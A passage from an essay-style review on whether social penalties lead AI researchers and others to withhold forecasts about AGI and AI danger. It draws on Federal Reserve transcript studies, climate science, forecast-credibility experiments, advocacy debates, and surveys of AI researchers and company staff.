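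Members had reasons other than fear to vote for a policy they had argued against. Meade suggested that some disagreements were too small to justify a formal dissent, that members may have thought frequent dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve, and that they may have wanted to support a chairman who had to defend the decision before Congress. They could also speak up to influence the next meeting without expecting to win the current one. Whatever their reasons, counting only votes would have underestimated the disagreement.

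Federal Reserve staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congressman Henry Gonzalez, most members learned that typed transcripts of the tapes had been kept in an archive. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay, and members came to assume that everything they said from then on would be published too. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

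Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared discussions before and after the discovery and found evidence that publication had made members more reluctant to dissent. This comparison could mislead, because the economy also changed and members may have had less to argue about.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of their reputation still to build, so publicity should affect them more. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, once said that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

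Hansen and colleagues followed the 19 people who were members in late 1993, from four years before then to four years after. They used software to sort what members said into topics, then used the topics to estimate how likely each speaker was to be agreeing with Greenspan. They separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepared for weeks, from the policy discussion, in which members had to react to a proposal Greenspan had just made.

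The middle column of the table gives the average change after 1993 for all 19 members. The last column gives the extra change for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Both are percentages of the average before the change.

| What members did | All members | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: numbers mentioned | +53% | +48% |
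| Policy discussion: numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |
| Policy discussion: separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Policy discussion: questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Policy discussion: estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

Members asked fewer questions and read out longer, better-documented statements, and newcomers changed the most. Editing may account for some of the average decline in questions, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and editors may have removed brief interruptions. But editing does not easily explain why newcomers changed more than veterans, unless editors removed newcomers' questions more often.

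The evidence on dissent is weaker. Relative to veterans, newcomers became slightly more likely to agree with Greenspan, but agreement did not rise in the committee as a whole. Publicity may therefore have had more effect on who disagreed than on the total amount of disagreement. The newcomer result was not statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40, or when they applied their newcomer test to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent.

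Publicity also seems to have made people prepare better. In the economic discussion, newcomers talked more about data and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. Colleagues, including Greenspan, became more likely to take up topics that newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity.

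That conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, Hansen and colleagues reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant did. Newcomers' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion came out at 47.5%, almost the same as the real result, although it was not statistically significant. Their extra attention to data topics did not reappear, so it is stronger evidence of better preparation. Second, the measure of influence is ambiguous. It counts newcomers as influential if colleagues later discuss the same topics, so a newcomer who plays safe by raising whatever the chairman is likely to discuss next would also score well.

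Some of the real debate may have moved outside the meetings. Greenspan used to visit the governors individually beforehand to tell them which way he was leaning. But the main results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out the governors, so these visits probably don't explain the results.

The Bank of England has tried to publish transcripts in a way that encourages its rate-setters to prepare without encouraging them to conform. They discuss policy freely on one day and read prepared statements on a second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay.

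### Climate scientists

Climate scientists are more like AI researchers than central bankers are. They forecast decades ahead, some of the outcomes they discuss would be catastrophic, and politicians attack them for their work. But the best-known evidence that they hold back is much weaker than the evidence from the Federal Reserve.

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that his colleagues' caution was hiding the danger that ice sheets could collapse. He recalled a lawyer asking him to name an expert who agreed that the sea would probably rise more than a metre this century. He couldn't name one on the spot, even though scientists in the field had expressed deep concern to him in conversation and by e-mail. Hansen also thought that scientists who played down the dangers had done better at getting research money. He wrote that the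 US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group's research after the group published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels.

Losing a grant over a paper is a social penalty. But this is one outspoken man's account of his own field, and the private concern he describes is too vague to compare with a public forecast. For example, a glaciologist who thought a one-metre rise in sea level had a 20% chance of happening could express deep worry in an e-mail and still honestly decline to tell a court that it was likely.

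Brysse and colleagues (2013) looked at published predictions instead, in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* They argued that scientific assessments had underestimated several important effects of warming and overestimated them less often. Sea level projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, show how this can happen. The panel's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel thought scientists understood the process too poorly to estimate it. The report stated this omission, but a reader who remembered only the range would have been too reassured.

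One objection is that Brysse and colleagues did not take a random sample of climate predictions, and examples of underestimation are easy to find in hindsight. Another is that a forecast can be too low simply because the model behind it is incomplete. Brysse and colleagues suggested that the cause was scientists' attachment to restraint, objectivity and dispassion, which makes a dramatic conclusion seem to need more proof than a dull one. Scientists who have absorbed these values would give the same low estimate in an anonymous survey, even with no fear of punishment, so if AI researchers share these values, anonymity won't reveal the bias.

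### Applying this to AI

The economists' forecasts could be checked quickly. The *Wall Street Journal* panel predicted interest rates six months ahead, and 33 of its members made at least 20 forecasts each, so an employer or a client could find out who forecast well. This also allowed Hong and colleagues to separate the penalty for being bold from the penalty for being wrong. The evidence from economics should therefore carry over fairly well to short-range claims about AI.

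It carries over less well to claims about AGI decades from now. A researcher who turns out to be right about AGI may not get credit until long after her promotion decision. The penalty for an unusual forecast should therefore weigh more heavily on her than on a stock analyst, whom a good record can eventually protect.

Members of the Federal Reserve's committee also had to say something at every meeting, so Hansen and colleagues could measure their caution from what they said. But an AI researcher can decline to be interviewed. If publicity makes newcomers at the Federal Reserve ask half as many questions, it might stop junior AI researchers from speaking publicly at all, and no analysis of published statements would detect that.

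Named forecasters' better preparation complicates any comparison between AI researchers' named and anonymous forecasts. A researcher may spend a week thinking about a date for AGI if she has to defend it under her own name, but only a minute if she is filling in an anonymous survey. If her two answers differ, the anonymous one is not necessarily more honest, because thinking harder may have changed her mind.

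## Whether audiences punish plain forecasts and wrong ones

The central bankers who asked fewer questions after 1993 were guessing how future readers of the transcripts would judge them, and they may have guessed wrong. An AI researcher who keeps a forecast to herself is making the same kind of guess. If audiences are more forgiving than she thinks, she is staying silent to avoid a penalty they would not impose.

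Psychologists have tested how people react to uncertain forecasts and to forecasts that seem to fail. The experiments below concern volcanoes, baseball and quizzes, so applying their results to AI takes some judgement. People who fear an AI catastrophe also have evidence, mostly from conversations in Washington, but they disagree about what it means.

### Giving a probability

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's claim that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want". If he was right, an expert who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 will lose her audience to one who says it is coming. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested this idea in 11 studies with 4,806 participants.

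In some of these studies, participants predicted sports games on the day of play, with help from advisers who based their advice on betting-market data. Gaertig and Simmons separated how confident an adviser sounded from how certain the advice was, though the two usually go together. Some advisers sounded unsure of themselves and began with "I am not sure, but I think". Others sounded confident but gave uncertain advice, either giving the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning, calling the Cubs "more likely" to win, or predicting a range of total points.

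Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave percentages or ranges. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception was that they disliked hearing "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

According to INSEAD Knowledge, participants preferred probabilities such as 73% or 85% to those close to 50%. AI forecasters often give the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, which may be the least impressive choice. A forecaster could seem more expert, without changing her view, by giving the later year by which she thinks AGI is 85% likely to have arrived.

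Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that, in all but one of their studies, participants were more inclined to follow an adviser's numerical forecast when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective people see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation leaves little room for doubt.

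A researcher who wants to put a probability on AGI therefore has little reason to fear being penalized just for stating a number. But the sports studies tested only ordinary opinions, such as giving the Cubs a 57% chance of winning. Many people would find a 57% chance of human extinction absurd, and a baseball study can't show whether stating the number makes that reaction stronger or weaker. Participants also judged the advice before they knew who had won.

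### After an "unlikely" event happens

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, studied how people judge a forecaster after an unlikely outcome happens. In their first experiment, 291 online participants read a volcanologist's forecast of whether lava from an erupting volcano would travel 3.5 kilometres. Some read that this was "unlikely", some read "20% likelihood", and others read both, in either order. They rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, then rated them again after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres.

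The volcanologist's credibility fell in every group, even though a 20% forecast allows for such an outcome. It fell most after "unlikely" and least after "20% likelihood", and the wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall. Credibility fell significantly more after "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than after the number alone. Before the outcome, the wording had made no reliable difference to credibility.

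In a second experiment, with 243 participants and a flood or forest fire instead of a volcano, credibility again fell most when the forecaster had said "unlikely". A forecast of 10–30% protected the forecaster's credibility about as well as one of 20%. In a third experiment, with 246 participants, there was no significant difference between forecasts of 20%, 15–25% and 10–30%.

Participants still penalised forecasters who used numbers. In the third experiment, where every forecast was numerical, the participants who were weaker at maths lowered their ratings by an average of 0.62 points after the flood and 1.07 points after the fire. When asked how correct the forecast had been, on a scale from 1 to 5, the weaker group gave it 2.8 and the stronger group 3.2. Those ratings are fairly generous for a forecast with a Brier score of 0.64.

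The ratings may matter less than they seem to. In the second experiment, participants offered to pay more for home insurance after the disaster, but the size of the increase did not depend significantly on whether the forecaster had used a word or a number.

Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" does more damage because it directs attention to the possibility that the event won't happen. In earlier research, people saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond any on the chart. If people take "unlikely" to mean nearly impossible, the forecaster looks wrong when the event happens.

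If AGI arrives by 2030, a sceptic who called that "unlikely" will probably look worse than a colleague who said 20%, even if both meant the same thing. Jenkins and colleagues recommend using numbers for unlikely events wherever possible.

That advice is less helpful to a forecaster who also cares how she is judged when she turns out to be right. Another team ran a similar test with 258 people and then with 601, using a financial adviser who thought a share had little chance of rising substantially. When the share rose anyway, an adviser who had given a number kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely". When it did not rise, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was seen as more credible, apparently because participants had taken the word as clear advice not to buy, and the advice had worked.

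In the larger experiment, "25%" had an advantage of 0.80 standard deviations over "unlikely" after an apparent miss, and "unlikely" had an advantage of 0.46 after a success. But a forecaster whose 25% forecasts are accurate has three successes for every miss. Weighted by how often each applies, the advantage is about 0.35 for "unlikely" and 0.20 for "25%". A sceptic who cares about her average reputation therefore has a reason to say "unlikely" despite the occasional embarrassment.

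More often, people who warn about AI have the opposite problem. They call something likely, and it doesn't happen on time. Jenkins and colleagues tested this case in an earlier paper, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, and found no difference between words and numbers. The team behind the financial adviser study found none either. So a researcher who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2028 doesn't seem to protect herself by saying "likely" instead of "75%".

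The claim "AI could soon be dangerous" is much vaguer than any forecast in these experiments. Even the vaguest of those named a definite event, and participants soon learned whether it had happened.

### Confidence that nobody can check

In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) compared people who made confident claims with people who merely seemed confident. Participants took a quiz in which they guessed emotions from photographs of faces, then chose between a confident and a cautious partner, whose score would affect their chance of winning $50. Half of the participants read how the candidates thought they had done in a practice round. The confident one claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people, and the cautious one thought he had probably scored below average. The other half watched videos in which the candidates gave only background facts,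 such as where they were from. The confident one spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly.

Participants then learned that both candidates had done equally badly. In the version where they met the candidates in person, they learned instead that both had been average. The table gives the share who chose the confident candidate before and after they learned this.

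| Experiment | Participants | Confident words: before, after | Confident manner: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male candidates, online | 444 | 68%, 40% | 69%, 67% |
| Repeat with a different quiz | 201 | 59%, 36% | 69%, 66% |
| Female candidates, online | 311 | 69%, 38% | 71%, 66% |
| Male candidates, in person | 256 | 60%, 37% | 66%, 65% |

Confident claims and a confident manner were both attractive at first. After the scores came out, most people rejected the candidate who had made a confident claim, but about two thirds still chose the one who had only looked confident.

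Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. In a further experiment with 462 participants, both candidates denied ever having been confident about the quiz. Participants found the denial more believable from a man who had only looked confident (3.6 out of 6) than from one who had boasted in writing (2.3). In another experiment, everyone watched the same videos, but some believed the candidate was taking the quiz and others that he was rating products online. Participants held his confident manner against him only when it was clearly about the quiz.

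The cautious candidates' ratings also depended on whether they had made a claim. In the first experiment, the man who had written that he probably scored below average kept the same average rating after the news, 3.19 out of 6, because he had been right. The rating of the man who had only looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45. This gap between the cautious candidates explains about two thirds of the difference between words and manner in that experiment, and harsher treatment of the boaster explains the rest. In the in-person version, the boaster's treatment explains more than half. So an accurate, checkable claim can protect a speaker's reputation even when the news is bad.

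Earlier studies of witnesses found something similar. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. In the experiments in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008), participants chose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Their choices depended more on calibration, meaning how well a witness's confidence matched her accuracy, than on confidence or accuracy alone.

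Audiences can't judge anyone's calibration on AGI, because nobody has a long record of settled forecasts about it. A pundit who seems certain that AI will change everything, or that it is a bubble, benefits from that confidence immediately, and is unlikely to lose the benefit later if he never names a date.

### Soares's case for speaking plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, argued that people who share his fears overestimate the penalty for saying so. He thought they also help to create that penalty, because listeners pick up on social cues and are more likely to treat the belief that AI will kill us all as shameful if the speaker acts as though it is. He thought listeners are more likely to take the threat seriously when the speaker presents it as obvious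 and serious. He saw no need to talk as if this were a fringe concern, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some of the most cited researchers say the problem is real.

Soares described a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried more that AI would start improving itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could begin in as little as three years.

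Soares couldn't share all the details of such dinners, so his main public evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but supported prudent steps against the worst case. Soares and Yudkowsky also approached people they were distantly connected to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, and most gave solid endorsements.

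Soares admitted that this evidence was selective. Few celebrities replied to e-mails sent without an introduction. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not endorse it publicly. Soares also defined courage as saying what one thinks the real problem is, and said that arrogance can cause a backlash.

The endorsements are weak evidence about how audiences in general respond. The authors picked the seven professionals, and even in a random sample, five out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 96%. A person can also praise a book without sharing its conclusion. Suzanne Spaulding, a former Homeland Security official, wrote that the book raised an "incredibly serious issue", which someone who thinks extinction improbable could also say.

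The people who declined to comment matter more to an AI researcher than the retired generals do, because colleagues in the field have more say over her next job or grant. Declining to endorse a book is not a punishment, but it doesn't show approval either. The politicians' private praise is also hard to interpret. They may have been hiding a real fear of AI from voters and colleagues (preference falsification), or just being polite to an author.

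In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares says he thinks it tends to backfire when advocates who fear superintelligence talk about deepfakes or job losses instead because they expect a better hearing. The arguments seem slightly off, for the same reasons the speaker considers those issues secondary, and listeners conclude that she is confused or not being honest. This is plausible, but his evidence is again his own conversations with officials.

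### The argument over SB 1047

Soares's main example of excessive caution was SB 1047, a California bill that he said more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of them his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction and to give the bill real force. The legislature weakened an already mild draft before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

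One of the friends who had helped write the bill took this as proof that Soares's advice was wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both treated AI as an ordinary industry. Soares thought the bill's mildness had encouraged this view, because people who expect everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports.

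Soares conceded that the veto fits both explanations, so it can't settle which is right. The friend later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what Washington found acceptable, but added that the success of blunt talk in 2025 did not show that it would have worked in 2023.

Other people who worry about AI argued about this in online replies to the essay. One critic said that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't think of anyone who would have switched to supporting it. On this view, advocates should save their credibility for measures that can pass. Soares replied that he recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public debate, though he said this might be hindsight. If he remembered correctly, both sides agreed that plain speech would lose votes but disagreed about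 whether those votes mattered most.

The same critic thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, the endorsements were a result of good timing. Soares answered that political staffers had received him well as early as summer 2023, and that blunt advocates deserved some credit for the later change.

The critic also doubted that colleagues were timid. In the critic's experience, people who had worked on SB 1047 were willing to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints on extreme risks. The dinner story might show only which worries officials share, not how to voice them. Soares said most of the people he had watched talking to officials did lack the courage of their convictions. Both were generalizing from people they knew, without a systematic count.

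Another critic gave a reason for moderation other than fear. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may believe that a badly designed halt to AI would make things worse, and so can't honestly say that the whole business is ridiculous and should stop. The critic offered a loose comparison with Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime, when a lot depended on how it ended.

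Some replies supported the view that the penalty had once been real. A contributor to a report written mostly in 2023 recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the words "extinction" and even "AGI". The contributor thought that pushing harder would have been counterproductive then, but no longer by 2025. Researchers who formed their habits in 2023 may therefore still be avoiding a penalty that has since shrunk. Others who did speak out faced personal attacks, which endorsement counts don't measure.

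### Whether holding back is lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, had made a harsher argument in 2023. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they wrote that too many of the investors, politicians and members of the AI safety community they had spoken to thought progress towards AGI should ideally stop but considered this infeasible. They said these people campaigned for something milder and kept quiet about their real view so that others would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads people to believe something false.

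Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to take stronger safety measures as their models become more capable. They argued that if worried experts praise these policies loudly and say only in private that they would rather stop, politicians will conclude that hardly anyone wants to stop. They said this was why people had repeatedly told them they were in the minority. They were describing pluralistic ignorance, and they blamed the people who kept quiet. They told anyone who felt stuck in the Overton window, the range of views that mainstream opinion accepts, that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

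Soares thought people would respond well to plain speech. Leahy and Alfour told their readers to expect "a personal hit in the short term" and to speak anyway. They believed that if leaders and funders stated their beliefs openly, it would be easier for others to do the same, much as each new dissenter in Kuran's model makes dissent easier for the next person.

The post gives no figures, so it can't show how common such silence was. It is also poor evidence of fear, because the motive alleged most often was a wish for influence, which is closer to tactical caution.

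One reader objected to the word "lying". The reader wrote that withholding an opinion can mislead people, but most people wouldn't call it a lie, and that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference.

Accusations like these can themselves become a social penalty, so people in this community can be penalized for sounding too calm as well as too alarmed. A researcher who sincerely believes that AI companies can continue safely under scaling policies has a reason to keep quiet if her colleagues have read that people who say so are probably lying for personal gain. Some people who replied to Soares's essay went further, calling for moral stigma against everyone who works in the AGI industry.

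### Blunt claims and checkable ones

Soares, Leahy and Alfour asked for blunt claims, but a blunt claim may not be checkable. "This could kill everyone" is blunt but gives no date. The official at Soares's dinner mentioned three years, but "as little as three years" doesn't rule out a later date. Leahy and Alfour wrote that there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies if AGI progress doesn't stop, but they set no deadline.

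But a checkable claim can be dull. A forecast that AI will write 90% of a certain company's new code by December 2027 would alarm few people, but it could easily prove wrong.

The experiments lend some support to Soares's advice about manner, because people preferred confident speakers from the start. They also suggest a remedy for a problem he complained about in the replies to his essay. He suspected that when officials ask how bad the situation is, experts who are unsure whether the risk is 25% or 90% waver and communicate only their doubt. An expert could instead say firmly that her estimate runs from 25% to 90% and that even the lower figure is unacceptable. Gaertig and Simmons's participants accepted ranges, though they objected to advisers who said they were not sure.

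The results are less encouraging for checkable claims. Stating a probability does little harm at first, but audiences think less of the forecaster if the forecast appears to fail, even if the probability was sound. The confident candidates in the videos, who had claimed nothing about the quiz, kept nearly all their supporters. A speaker who cared only about approval would therefore say bluntly that the danger is real, or that it isn't, without giving a date.

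## What AI researchers report in surveys and interviews

Even if audiences reward speakers who avoid giving dates, AI researchers may not feel any pressure to avoid them. In several studies since 2022, people who work in AI reported what they believe, what they think their colleagues believe, or how safe they feel raising a concern at work. None of them were asked whether fear had ever led them to withhold a forecast, or how often a forecast had brought them abuse. The evidence about fear therefore comes from passing remarks and answers to related questions.

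### Company staff and academics

The most direct evidence comes from Field and colleagues, who invited 182 people and interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. They asked about AI systems that could take over AI research and the intelligence explosion that might follow. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Field and colleagues identified the people they quoted by number instead of name.

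All the participants at leading companies said they regularly discussed the subject at work. One scientist said the company's leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said even colleagues who didn't believe in AGI joined in, whereas in academia "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something".

The person who made that remark worked for a company, so it is second-hand, and the words "or something" suggest that no particular grant was at stake. The best testimony from inside academia comes from a PhD student, who said that anyone who raised such scenarios among academics risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the same ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley.

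A professor described a milder pressure, saying that scepticism is part of academic culture and that people who don't criticize seem uninformed. Field and colleagues traced this attitude to decades of broken promises about AI and to peer review, which rewards criticism. In this culture, doubting an intelligence explosion is the safe way to look competent.

The academics' doubts were probably at least partly sincere, since they were more sceptical than company staff even in interviews that promised anonymity. The difference may have other explanations. Company staff see progress first-hand, and one former employee said insiders had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Participants at the companies said strong believers often leave academia to join them. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

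Company staff who doubt that AI will soon improve itself may also feel pressure. Participants generally said that their colleagues held similar views, and a doubter may hesitate to contradict leaders who keep raising the subject. No participant complained of this in the interviews. One company scientist was happy to tell the interviewer that change would be gradual, and that others were wrong to expect self-improvement to suddenly start working one day.

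Researchers may also be free to discuss a forecast with colleagues but not to publish it. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep a model in-house if it could do AI research. If they do, employees' forecasts may rest on evidence they can't share, whether or not they fear a penalty for speaking.

The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues found seven participants through their publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations. People who publish papers about AI improving itself have already accepted some risk of ridicule, and the 157 people who did not take part may include the most nervous as well as the busiest. Only Severin Field identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would find the same ones. The interviewers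 had no set question about stigma, so the few mentions of it don't show how common it is.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

If ridicule kept many researchers quiet, their colleagues would probably misjudge what the field believes, a situation known as pluralistic ignorance. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) measured such misjudgements in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

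Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of the field would agree, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that criterion. The figures for actual agreement leave out respondents who didn't take a side.

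| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
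| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| NLP research will have a positive impact on the world in future | 71% | 87% |

The first three rows are evidence against the idea that NLP researchers were hiding widespread alarm from one another. A minority thought an AI catastrophe was plausible, and the average guess about the size of that minority was almost exactly right.

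But an accurate average can hide large individual errors. If 55% of respondents had guessed 10% and the rest had guessed 70%, the average would also have been 37%, and everyone would have been badly wrong. Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by how confident they were in their guesses. Across the whole survey, even the most accurate group missed by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The group that felt completely confident was the least accurate, missing by 20.9 points.

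Michael and colleagues also warned that people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess closer to 50%. A respondent who suspected that 25% of colleagues feared a catastrophe could have moved that guess towards 50% and ended up near 36% by luck.

Respondents misjudged their peers' views most on scaling. Of those who took a side, 83% doubted that bigger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve any important problem, but respondents thought only about half did. So the clearest case of pluralistic ignorance involved doubts about AI progress rather than fear of AI. This misperception could have arisen even if the doubters were not afraid to speak, because a few prominent enthusiasts can make a view look popular. Michael and colleagues suspected that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what the field thought. The survey's statement was also extreme, so people who expected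 a lot from scaling could still reject it. Opinion may have changed a great deal since 2022.

Michael and colleagues guessed at who was keeping quiet on other subjects. More researchers than their colleagues expected had a low opinion of the field's scientific standards, perhaps because these researchers were less likely to say so publicly. More people than expected also thought NLP would do good, which suggested that pessimists were over-represented in public debate. The survey had no questions that could test either idea.

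The catastrophe statement is also far from checkable. "Plausible" might mean 1% to one reader and 30% to another. A member of the survey's team wrote in *Survey of NLP Researchers* that respondents had interpreted the statement in many different ways. Some pictured software that fails in unfamiliar conditions and launches weapons. Others said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than all-out nuclear war. Researchers who can guess how many colleagues accept the statement may still not know what dates or probabilities those colleagues have in mind.

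Even if researchers knew one another's views, the public record could be misleading. Researchers who talk frankly at conferences but write cautiously for publication would guess their colleagues' views correctly, while legislators and journalists would see only the cautious version.

### Speaking up inside AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit based in Berlin, helps employees of AI companies who want to report dangers or misconduct. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the non-profit's founder, Karl Koch, described early results from an anonymous survey of AI company employees. He said that 55% of respondents didn't know that their company's whistleblowing policy existed or where to find it, although the company claimed to have one. About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks. More than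 90% knew of no organization that supports whistleblowers, and none had much confidence that the government would understand a report or act on it.

Koch did not say how many people answered. He mentioned conversations with 170 governance researchers and some company insiders, but those were background research for the organization, not survey responses. If 20 employees answered, 55% would be 11 people, and even in a random sample the true share could be from about 32% to 77%. With 200 answers, the range would be about 48% to 62%.

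The sample wasn't random either. AIWI sent links through its own network and later made a public call for responses, so employees who were already worried may have been more likely to reply. AIWI also campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and evidence that employees don't know about these policies supports that campaign.

AIWI's *AI Companies*, the web page for that campaign, quotes two respondents. One said it felt uncomfortable to ask about the company's procedures. The other expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider also said that managers would automatically find out if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. These are the clearest expressions of personal fear from company staff in any of these studies, but there are only three, and AIWI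 chose which to publish.

These findings seem to conflict with the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which company staff described open discussion that their leaders encouraged. Both accounts could be true, because an engineer can speculate over lunch about AI that improves itself without accusing anyone, but if she reports that her team skipped a safety test, she accuses her manager. Publishing a forecast falls between these cases, since someone who does so accuses nobody but might embarrass the company or alarm its customers. Neither study shows how an employer would react to a public forecast.

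Koch's results also show why fear is hard to separate from uncertainty. One respondent had difficulty telling appropriate concerns from inappropriate ones and saw a risk of turning minor issues into major crises. That person might stay silent even if fully protected from retaliation.

AIWI later noted that, among the cases it could identify over twelve months, insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists far more often than they had gone public. We would expect this if employees feared retaliation, but fear of being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement could produce the same pattern.

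Some of the survey results may be out of date. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was preparing to publish its whistleblowing policy in late 2025. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had already published its policy, expanded it in January 2026. But Koch told Transformer that another AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. An employee of that company who heard about the letter would have had a new reason to ignore AIWI's survey.

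AIWI has since developed another survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about barriers to speaking up, among other things, and AIWI has promised a report. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, so it is hard to tell whether they work for any of them. AIWI plans to screen out impostors by asking trivia questions that only insiders could answer and by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. However, the same web page promises "no metadata collection", a contradiction that nervous employees may well notice.

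Surveys about whistleblowing can also miss employees who think their company exaggerates the power or danger of its models. These employees usually have no misconduct to report, unless the exaggeration misleads investors, but they may still worry about what colleagues would think of them for saying so.

### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Many AI researchers may be silent about AI risk because they have hardly considered it. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that most AI researchers probably didn't think about AI that automates AI research. An earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), tested how familiar AI experts were with the ideas behind worries about AI risk. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They were mostly academics, with some industry staff and about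 ten safety researchers.

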